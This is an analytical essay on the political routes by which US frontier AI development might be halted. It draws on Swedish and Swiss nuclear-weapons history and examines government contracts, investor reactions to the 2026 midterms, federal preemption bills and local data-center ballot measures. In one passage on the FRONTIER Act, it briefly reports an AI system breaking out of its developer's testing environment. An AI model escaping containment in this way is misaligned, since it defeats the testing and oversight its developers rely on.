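| The legal right to train and sell models | Congress, state legislatures, courts, and foreign regulators in their own markets | could halt development if it covered every developer |
| Protection from lawsuits | courts, Congress and state legislatures | makes development more expensive and riskier |

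A developer that wants a new data center needs a building permit and an electricity connection, and the project fails if nobody grants them, so the default favors the companies' opponents. Companies can train a model, by contrast, unless somebody prohibits it. This is probably one reason so much opposition to AI has focused on data centers. In March 2026 the largest companies tried to reduce some of that opposition by promising President Trump that they would build or buy new power sources for their data centers and pay for upgrades to the grid, as Daly (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*.

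Government contracts have already been tested. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

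Meanwhile Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. Growth slowed, but Mowshowitz attributes that mostly to stronger competition and a period when the company's models compared less well with others. The dispute may still do damage, since Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But an open fight with the president did not stop a frontier developer from growing quickly. The government also wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI and was not trying to slow the technology down.

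Trade restrictions have had a similarly limited effect at home. Nvidia needs export licenses to sell its most advanced chips to China, but it expects about $130 billion in revenue next quarter while assuming no Chinese sales of data center computing products. Refusing an export license keeps chips from a foreign buyer and may leave more for American ones. Blocking imports would be more serious, because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips, but an American president would have to want to cut off American companies.

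Lawsuits could become a bigger threat. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Nuclear power faced the same problem in the 1950s. Companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited their liability. AI developers have gone ahead without an equivalent law. They evidently find the risk tolerable for now, but a very large court award might lead them or their lenders to reconsider.

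### How many targets are there?

Frontier AI development is concentrated in a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They all need advanced chips, and Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies in a single quarter equaled more than 25% of the total spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A regulator could begin monitoring frontier training with a short list of companies, and large data centers are hard to hide. In these respects AI is easier to regulate than most industries, and an order covering every large developer could be fairly simple to enforce.

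Nvidia is not quite a single point of failure, because Google designs its own AI chips and has begun selling systems built around them, and AMD competes with Nvidia directly. All three rely largely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for its most advanced machines. So the part of the supply chain with the fewest alternatives lies outside the United States, where American voters and state governments have little say. The federal government has some influence over TSMC and ASML, and has used it to keep technology from China.

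Having few targets makes a halt easier to enforce, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to order one. The same House, Senate and president have to agree on a law no matter how many companies it applies to. A small group of rich companies may also find it easier to organize against the law. The Swedish program had even fewer targets, but it was vulnerable because it depended on government money.

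### Can voters frighten investors?

Investors come closest to holding a veto over AI companies' budgets. Even without a new law, they might refuse to pay for the next round of construction if political opposition made them expect lower profits. The congressional elections of November 3, 2026, briefly tested this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters in several states backed restrictions on data centers. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on approving new data centers until the state had protections for electricity and water. Texas has 27 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, according to a Wells Fargo estimate in Mollman (2026), *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*.

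The stock market at first welcomed the result. The Dow Jones index rose 3 percent on November 4, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years, according to Gioino's *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). But shares in Vistra, a power producer, fell 14 percent, and shares in Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, fell 13 percent. Fear spread the next day, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, their worst one-day falls since April 2025. Nvidia fell about 9 percent, and the chipmakers AMD and Micron fell about 17 percent each. The Nasdaq's fall alone wiped out about $2.5 trillion, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026).

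The election was probably the main trigger, but investors were already nervous. The Nasdaq had fallen by more than 500 points on four other days since mid-October, and higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller companies to raise money. Some technology companies had also just reported weaker earnings.

A lower share price makes it harder for a company to raise money by selling new shares, to borrow, or to pay its staff in stock, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. Amazon can finance a great deal from its existing businesses, whereas CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, has borrowed heavily to build its data centers. CoreWeave's shares had lost about 18 percent over two days by the afternoon of November 5, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Investor pressure would therefore hit the smaller and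 more indebted companies first, and the largest companies might buy those companies' data centers cheaply.

But the largest companies are less financially secure than they were. Fitzgerald found that the free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, fell 70 percent in a year to about $62 billion. Three of the four spent more than they took in during the third quarter. If spending keeps rising faster than income, the companies will need to borrow more, and lenders' opinions will matter more.

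Still, nobody quoted in these reports predicted a halt, even on the worst day. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, estimated that at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would now disappear, and that up to 20 percent might face much longer regulatory delays. He still expected the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every large cloud company was thinking about whether to build abroad. Moving projects abroad would reduce construction in the United States without ending the companies' work on AI.

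Prices also recovered quickly. By November 11 Wall Street was almost back to its level before the fall (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). Shares then fell again and partly recovered. On December 1 the S&P 500 closed at 7,404 (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*), about 4 percent below its level on the day after the election. It's hard to blame voters for that gap, because the AP attributed the market's two-month slide mainly to doubts about whether AI would earn enough to justify the investment. Anthropic still went public, and its shares were trading by December 1.

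Political risk and doubts about profit can reinforce each other. A moratorium makes compute scarcer, and Anthropic already blames its operating loss mainly on compute it bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. If restrictions raised costs and customers refused to pay more, investors might decide that the whole business was a mistake, which could cause a long slump in construction. But this would be an unreliable way to achieve a halt, because investors would return once profits looked likely again, regardless of voters' concerns.

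Falling share prices can also protect the industry. Trump blamed the November crash on the Democrats' victory and reminded Americans that their retirement savings had fallen with it. The more people's savings depend on AI companies, the easier this accusation is to make, and the more a politician risks by threatening those companies. Hinojosa and others won before the crash, so we don't yet know how voters would respond to a candidate whose promises had visibly cost them money.

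### Would a government project be easier to stop?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Private companies would therefore have done much of the work. The original Manhattan Project also relied on contractors, such as the chemical company DuPont, but the army owned the plants and the government was the only customer.

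Trump launched the narrower Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use them to train AI for research. It compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The department runs Genesis with money from Congress, so opponents could try to cancel it much as they would any other federal program. Even if they succeeded, Amazon, Google and other companies would continue developing their own models.

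Full state control is still more a risk that companies warn about than a plan that anyone is carrying out. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists possible nationalization as a political risk. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about control over how the military could use its models, and it left the company in private hands. After the elections, Trump said his policy was to help states that want data centers attract them.

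If the government did take over frontier development, opponents would gain some of the means that worked against the bomb. A new president could dismiss the project's head or order the work to stop. Shareholders would no longer have future profits at stake, although the government would probably have had to compensate them. Most importantly, the default would change from continuing to stopping, because a project funded by annual appropriations would run out of money unless Congress renewed them.

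But a government project would also bypass many of the people who can object now. Hymans gives the example of India's Atomic Energy Act of 1948, which exempted the country's nuclear commission from the usual health, environmental and industrial regulations and let it use secrecy to keep parliament from examining its work. An AI project on federal land, with a military purpose, might likewise escape the town councils and state regulators who can obstruct a commercial data center. In many advanced countries, by contrast, environmental movements forced governments to accept more checks on nuclear policy, and private companies took over much of the industry while remaining heavily regulated. In most of those countries, these changes added veto players and slowed nuclear development.

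So private ownership doesn't always protect an industry from vetoes. Nuclear companies needed official permission at almost every step, whereas AI companies need it for their buildings but mostly not for their models. Nationalizing AI would make it easier for a president to stop its development, but harder for most other people to do so. That would help opponents of AI only if they could elect a president who agrees with them.

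Secrecy would be the main danger, since it kept most of Congress from questioning the original Manhattan Project. Hiding a frontier AI project today would be much harder. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much in about two weeks. Congress would notice a request on that scale, and neighbors would notice the power lines. The government could more easily hide what the computers were doing. France needed a separate extraction plant before its civilian reactors could supply a bomb, but a data center that Congress had funded for medical research could start training a frontier model without any new construction.

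## Could a split in the governing party stop it?

A divided governing party struggles to approve anything new. Sweden's Social Democrats were divided over nuclear weapons from the mid-1950s, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept the party together by postponing the decision until most of the bomb's supporters had changed their minds. Both American parties are divided over AI, and Congress also keeps postponing decisions about it.

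### How Erlander kept postponing the bomb

Until 1954 only a small circle of Swedish politicians, officers and scientists discussed nuclear weapons. Then Nils Swedlund, the Supreme Commander, published a report calling for them, and the parties had to take positions. By 1955, as Jonter recounts, the Conservatives wanted the bomb, the Liberals leaned towards it, and the Centre Party was undecided. In the governing Social Democratic party, some leading members wanted the bomb and others opposed it, while a pacifist wing objected to any expansion of the armed forces. The Federation of Social Democratic Women, led by Inga Thorsson, belonged to that wing and became the bomb's strongest opponent.

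Erlander still favored the bomb and would have preferred no public debate. He wanted his party to agree before he negotiated with the Liberals and Conservatives. The government first met on the question in November 1955, and the Social Democrats' board took it up in February 1956. Before the board met, Erlander sounded out leading members on both sides, then proposed waiting. He argued that the government didn't yet know enough about what making a bomb would involve. He also argued that a Swedish decision to build one might complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and encourage other countries to follow.

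Waiting gave opponents time to campaign and let supporters continue technical preparations. Even so, Thorsson announced at the meeting that her federation would oppose the bomb publicly, and she and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, walked out in protest. The rest of the board agreed to put off the decision until 1958.

By 1958 the Social Democrats were no closer to agreeing. The government therefore recommended the "protection" program to parliament instead of the "device" program, and said it was too early for a final decision. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed. The Conservatives, the bomb's firmest supporters in parliament, said they wanted tactical nuclear weapons but would not press for a final decision yet.

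That December Erlander announced a party committee to study the question. He chaired it himself and appointed members from both sides. At the end of 1959 it concluded that parliament could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide, by which time international events would show whether Sweden could be safe without nuclear weapons. Defense research would continue, as long as it did not aim directly at making a weapon.

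Meanwhile Erlander had begun to doubt the bomb but kept his doubts even from other party leaders. He stepped back from the debate, which left the bomb's opponents free to campaign. Thorsson organized local meetings, and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, pushed for disarmament at the United Nations. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a campaign group, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons (AMSA). It recruited across most of the political spectrum and sent prominent academics and cultural figures to speak at debates. AMSA barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that nobody could dismiss it as a communist front. Labor unions, churches and temperance groups also came out against the bomb. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles about the bomb between 1954 and 1959.

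Between 1957 and 1965, support for nuclear weapons among Swedes fell from 40 to 17 percent, opposition rose from 36 to 69 percent, and the share who were unsure fell from 24 to 14 percent. Opposition rose by 33 points while the unsure share fell by only 10, so on balance most of the new opponents had once been supporters. The polls can't show how much of this shift the campaigners caused. In the same years, American strategists became less attached to massive nuclear retaliation, and Sweden took a leading part in disarmament talks. Erlander also changed his mind, telling Undén in 1961 that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

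### Why waiting worked

The women's federation had no formal power to block anything, and Tsebelis counts governing parties, not the factions inside them, as veto players. But Erlander wanted to keep his party united, so a faction willing to oppose him in public had some of the influence of a veto player. In the mid-1950s he might have found a parliamentary majority for the bomb by joining with the Conservatives and Liberals, but he would probably have lost part of his own party.

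Waiting suited the bomb's opponents because it left Sweden without one. They never had to win a vote against nuclear weapons, which they might well have lost in 1956. Supporters accepted the delay because research continued and they could hope to be better prepared when the decision came. They misjudged this, because the research produced designs but very little plutonium, while the public turned against the bomb and American policy made it harder to build.

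Because Erlander also changed his mind, it is harder to credit the party split alone with stopping the bomb. If he had still wanted it in 1961, he might have used the delay to build up plutonium, as French governments did.

### Who disagrees with whom in Washington

From January 2027 the United States will have a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, so no single party will govern. President Trump will stay in office until January 2029 even if his party splits, so Republicans who dislike his AI policy have less leverage over him than Thorsson had over Erlander.

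Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts the people involved in AI politics into six groups, some of which cut across party lines. The Tech Right, mostly investors and technology executives, wants light regulation and a single federal law. The AI Safety faction thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier developers. AI Populists object mainly to who controls AI. Many MAGA Populists, who support Trump but distrust large technology companies, agree with them about data centers. The other two groups, AI Ethics and the Pragmatists, influence debates and the wording of bills but spent no money on the elections.

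Trump has been the most prominent Republican supporter of building. In August he wrote that communities that refused data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Representative Jay Obernolte of California has long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but now also accepts independent safety audits of the largest developers. Chip Roy, a conservative representative from Texas, calls overriding state laws a "non-starter". Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa has a bill to protect AI company employees who report dangers. Trump's cabinet is also divided. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of safety concerns, while some of his colleagues have begun to take them more seriously.

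Democrats disagree mostly about how much to concede to get a federal law. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts negotiated a proposal with Obernolte, and Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia joined them. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a moratorium on new data centers. Democratic governors are also divided. Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed a broad AI law that the industry asked him to veto, while Jared Polis of Colorado signed a weaker replacement for his state's AI law.

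Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) uses journalists' scores for every member of Congress, from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The close averages are consistent with disagreement inside each party, but they could also mean that nearly everyone held the same moderate view.

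Thorsson's faction wanted Sweden to have no bomb, but no American faction as influential as hers wants to stop the development of more capable AI. Most American arguments about AI are over which rules the companies should follow, who should write them, and where the data centers should go.

### What the midterms can and cannot show

The Democrats won a large victory on November 3, 2026. Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) reported that by November 6 they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, with some races still undecided. Democrats critical of data centers also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

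AI money flowed through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs, of which the Tech Right spent $27.9 million and the AI Safety and Populist groups $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. On either count, the industry's critics had substantial funding, partly because one frontier developer, Anthropic, funded many of the campaigns for stronger rules.

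| Network | Main backers | What it wants | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | lost three competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | binding rules for frontier developers | its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
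| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | to make the AI industry's money harmful to candidates who take it | every candidate they opposed lost |

The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had eleven targets between them, and all were defeated, though that total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him.

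Candidates' party apparently mattered more than which AI group supported them, and it explains the results more simply than a voter backlash against the industry's allies. Public First supported candidates of both parties who wanted stronger AI rules. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported, beat Republican Scott Singer, whom Public First supported.

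Primaries are more informative here because the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat one critic without producing a friendlier representative.

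In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of those asked rated AI and data centers as a major or even crucial influence on how they voted. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on this kind of answer. But the same pollsters found that voters were most concerned with the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, 2026). Smith writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

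These findings can all be true, because many voters thought of data centers as a cost-of-living issue. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that voters resented tax breaks for data center builders while their own electricity bills rose. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, almost twice what all the AI super PACs spent. Someone who voted on this basis may have wanted cheaper electricity and had no view on frontier models. Voters could also name several major factors, and the NBC question combined AI with data centers, so we can't tell from the 56 percent how many votes either one changed.

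Newsweek's count of defeated incumbents is weak for a different reason. It omits the share of AI boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, so it can't show whether being a booster made defeat more likely. When the article was published, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. So were two of the five defeated Republican senators, though the article gives 60 percent, apparently by adding Graham for receiving AI money. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, about 12 of any 15 losers would be boosters by chance alone.

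There is better evidence that public opinion has moved. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that Americans were evenly split over data centers in a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap. In May 2026, 7 in 10 told Gallup they opposed having an AI data center in their own community. The polls came from different organizations, so the comparison is rough, but the change looks much faster than the Swedish one. It is also narrower, because Swedes who turned against the bomb opposed the weapon itself, whereas an American can oppose a nearby data center and still use AI every day.

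### Seventeen months of fighting over state laws

The fight over preemption is the clearest test of what party splits can do to AI policy. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies want it because states have been passing many AI laws of their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

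In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large budget bill. According to Bullock, the ban would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with essentially nothing. Republicans controlled the Senate but disagreed about the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise with her fellow Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main backer, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

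Trump then tried to get around Congress with an executive order, signed on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Neither the order nor these later steps had the force of a statute.

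The pressure may have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give notice. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. The president had less success elsewhere. Illinois lawmakers passed a law on the largest AI models, also in May. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

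On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, with unprecedented hacking abilities. Their draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Licensed outside auditors would have checked the developers' work. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said in a document explaining the draft that state attorneys general would share in enforcing the federal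 rules.

Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the draft, but it drew objections from many sides. Roy rejected preemption from the right. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no" in a joint statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, an industry group, worried that audits would expose trade secrets. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. He also noted that neither sponsor seemed to have their party leaders'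 support.

The six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it would stop states from adding obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, justified the bill by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Carson's group welcomed the changes but still objected to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

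On November 19, two weeks after the elections, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which means the federal rules would become a minimum and states could keep stricter ones. This removes most of what the industry wanted from a federal law, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29.

Party splits helped to defeat the ten-year ban, slowed its successors and kept states free to regulate. But opponents of preemption only had to block a change. Anyone who wants Congress to restrict AI has to pass a bill, and the new majority may not be large enough. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that AI bills will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. An override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives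 if everyone voted. The Democrats have 54 and 259 seats, so they would need all of their own members plus 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

### Who benefits from waiting

The state laws that survived the preemption fight also fall far short of halting AI development. California requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Bullock notes that xAI complies with a short, general document. A developer that follows such a law can keep training larger models.

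The companies kept building while Congress argued about which level of government should regulate AI. Delay in Washington is therefore more like delay in France, where it helped the bomb's supporters, than delay in Sweden. If the president and Congress wait to decide, AI companies will have more computers and better models, and more people will have money at stake.

A law could reverse this. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, so a later deadlock in Congress would have given the states their powers back. Congress could similarly allow companies to train frontier models only until a certain date unless it voted to renew the permission. A divided party could then stop AI development by failing to agree, much as the Social Democrats stopped the bomb. But Congress would first have to pass that law, probably over the president's veto.

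## Could voters stop it at the ballot box?

In some places, citizens can put a law to a vote themselves. Switzerland allows this nationally, and its voters decided two proposals about nuclear weapons, in 1962 and 1963. They sided with the government both times, and planning for a bomb continued. Switzerland never built one, but the votes were not the reason, though people often assume they were.

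### What the Swiss voted on

A Swiss popular initiative is a citizens' proposal to amend the constitution. In the 1960s, sponsors had to collect 50,000 signatures. The amendment then needed a double majority, meaning a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of voters in more than half of the cantons, Switzerland's states. Sponsors could therefore win the national vote and still lose because too many small rural cantons voted no.

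The Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament, a campaign group formed in 1958, proposed banning nuclear weapons outright. On April 1, 1962, voters rejected the ban by 537,138 to 286,895, with about 35 percent in favor. Opponents used the same neutrality argument the government had made in 1958.

The Social Democrats had launched a milder initiative in July 1959, which would have kept nuclear weapons legal but required a popular vote before the army could have any. The National Council, the lower house of parliament, debated it on December 13, 1962. The record, *Ausrüstung der schweizerischen Armee mit Atomwaffen* (1962), explains why the initiative had to be a constitutional amendment. A 1907 law let parliament alone decide how to arm the troops. Changing that law would have been enough, but Swiss citizens could propose only constitutional amendments.

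Parliament could have changed the law itself to let citizens demand a vote on nuclear weapons by petition, and the Social Democrats were ready to withdraw their initiative in return. A National Council committee split 11–11 on whether to ask the government for a report on the idea, and its chairman broke the tie in favor. After receiving the report, the committee rejected the idea by 12 votes to 11.

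The majority worried that a public campaign would expose military secrets and that a vote would take too long in a crisis. Supporters replied that citizens would decide only the principle, that buying nuclear weapons in normal times would be slow anyway, and that the government could use emergency powers in an emergency. On May 26, 1963, voters rejected the Social Democrats' initiative by 451,238 to 274,061, with about 38 percent in favor.

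If voters had accepted the proposal, they would have gained a veto, but they could have used it only once parliament was ready to equip the army with nuclear weapons. Switzerland never got that far. Planners could have gone on studying bomb designs and looking for uranium without voters' approval.

In the short run, the votes may have helped the bomb's supporters. In the December debate, committee spokesman Hayoz argued that there was no need to discuss nuclear arms in principle, because parliament, the voters and the cantons had settled the question by rejecting the ban. The votes may not have caused the burst of planning that followed, but they removed a reason to hold back.

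Historians think the votes restrained the government at most indirectly, through the tradition of democratic approval that Stussi-Lauterburg mentions. After 1963 ministers knew that more than a third of voters wanted to forbid or restrict nuclear weapons, and that French- and Italian-speaking Switzerland had voted for the ban. Buying a bomb would have meant imposing it on regions that had rejected it. The Social Democrats had also held two of the seven seats in the government since the end of 1959. These were good reasons to keep putting off a decision. But the government was already cautious in private in 1958, before anyone had voted, so the votes probably reinforced its caution more than they created it.

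Only men took part, since Swiss women could not vote nationally until 1971. In Sweden the Social Democratic women were the bomb's strongest opponents, but nobody knows whether Swiss women would have changed either result.

Swiss voters did later use an initiative to block nuclear technology. In September 1990 they approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear power plants, but on the same day rejected a proposal to phase out the existing ones, which already supplied them with electricity. American voters have so far treated AI similarly, restricting new data centers while leaving existing ones alone.

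### Forty-six votes out of forty-seven

By November 13, 2026, American voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centers that year, and 46 of the results went against development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Voters in ten states decided 41 of the measures on November 3, and 40 of those results went against development. Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

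These measures vary widely. According to a breakdown by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, cited in Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, voters on November 3 passed five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and two measures that only expressed opposition. Other measures changed zoning rules or required a popular vote on projects above a certain size. The categories are a little uncertain, because Trapnell counts seven full bans, in five Ohio towns and one town each in California and Florida.

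| Type of measure | Example | Result | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Piqua, Ohio | passed | cannot build in the town |
| Size cap | Defiance, Ohio: 25 megawatts | passed | can build only small data centers |
| Moratorium | Hollis, Maine: 180 days | vote due December 8 | has to wait |
| Voter approval of a project | Janesville, Wisconsin: one former factory site, if the project costs over $450 million | passed | has to win a local vote |
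| Voter approval of tax support | Port Washington, Wisconsin | passed | may have to pay more of the costs |
| Bond financing | Clarksville, Arkansas | passed | keeps cheaper financing |
| Extra review | Harwood, North Dakota | failed | avoids extra hearings and reports |
| Advisory question | towns in Illinois and New Jersey | went against data centers | none in law |

The 25-megawatt cap, which several Ohio towns adopted, would stop a frontier developer almost as surely as a full ban. The largest AI data centers draw a gigawatt or more, at least 40 times the limit. A data center for a hospital or a bank could still fit under the cap.

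Port Washington's measure is less direct. Wisconsin cities can create tax incremental districts, which use the extra property tax from a new development to pay for roads, sewers and other development costs. In April 2026, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a popular vote before the city creates any such district worth more than $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. They were reacting to construction they did not want, as Krawczyk (2026) explains in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. The city council could previously approve these districts by itself. Voters now have the kind of veto over them that the Swiss Social Democrats had wanted over nuclear weapons. But a developer rich enough to pay for its own roads and sewers can avoid the vote by doing without the district.

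Business groups sued to keep the measure off the ballot. City officials said they largely agreed with the groups but had to hold the vote. A judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court might later invalidate the result, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

The exception on November 3 was Harwood, where residents voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large industrial projects. The proposal would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a project. It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor, Blake Hankey, said it would also have burdened other businesses and cost a small city too much, so this was hardly a vote in favor of data centers. Supporters blamed their defeat on a campaign against the measure,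 according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

Developers won more clearly in Clarksville on December 1. The city council had approved two bond issues in July for a data center owned by Serverfarm, and opponents collected 425 signatures to force a vote on each. Residents upheld both, which lets the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds, as Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. In deals like this, the city usually owns the project on paper and leases it to the company, which repays the bonds and makes agreed payments in place of property tax. The bond limit is more than eight times the project's announced cost. Most of it is for equipment and improvements, so it may also cover later generations of computers.

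Even if Clarksville had voted no, the data center could have gone ahead with other financing. Construction began months before the vote, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026). The two results bring the year's total to 49 decided measures, 46 of them against development.

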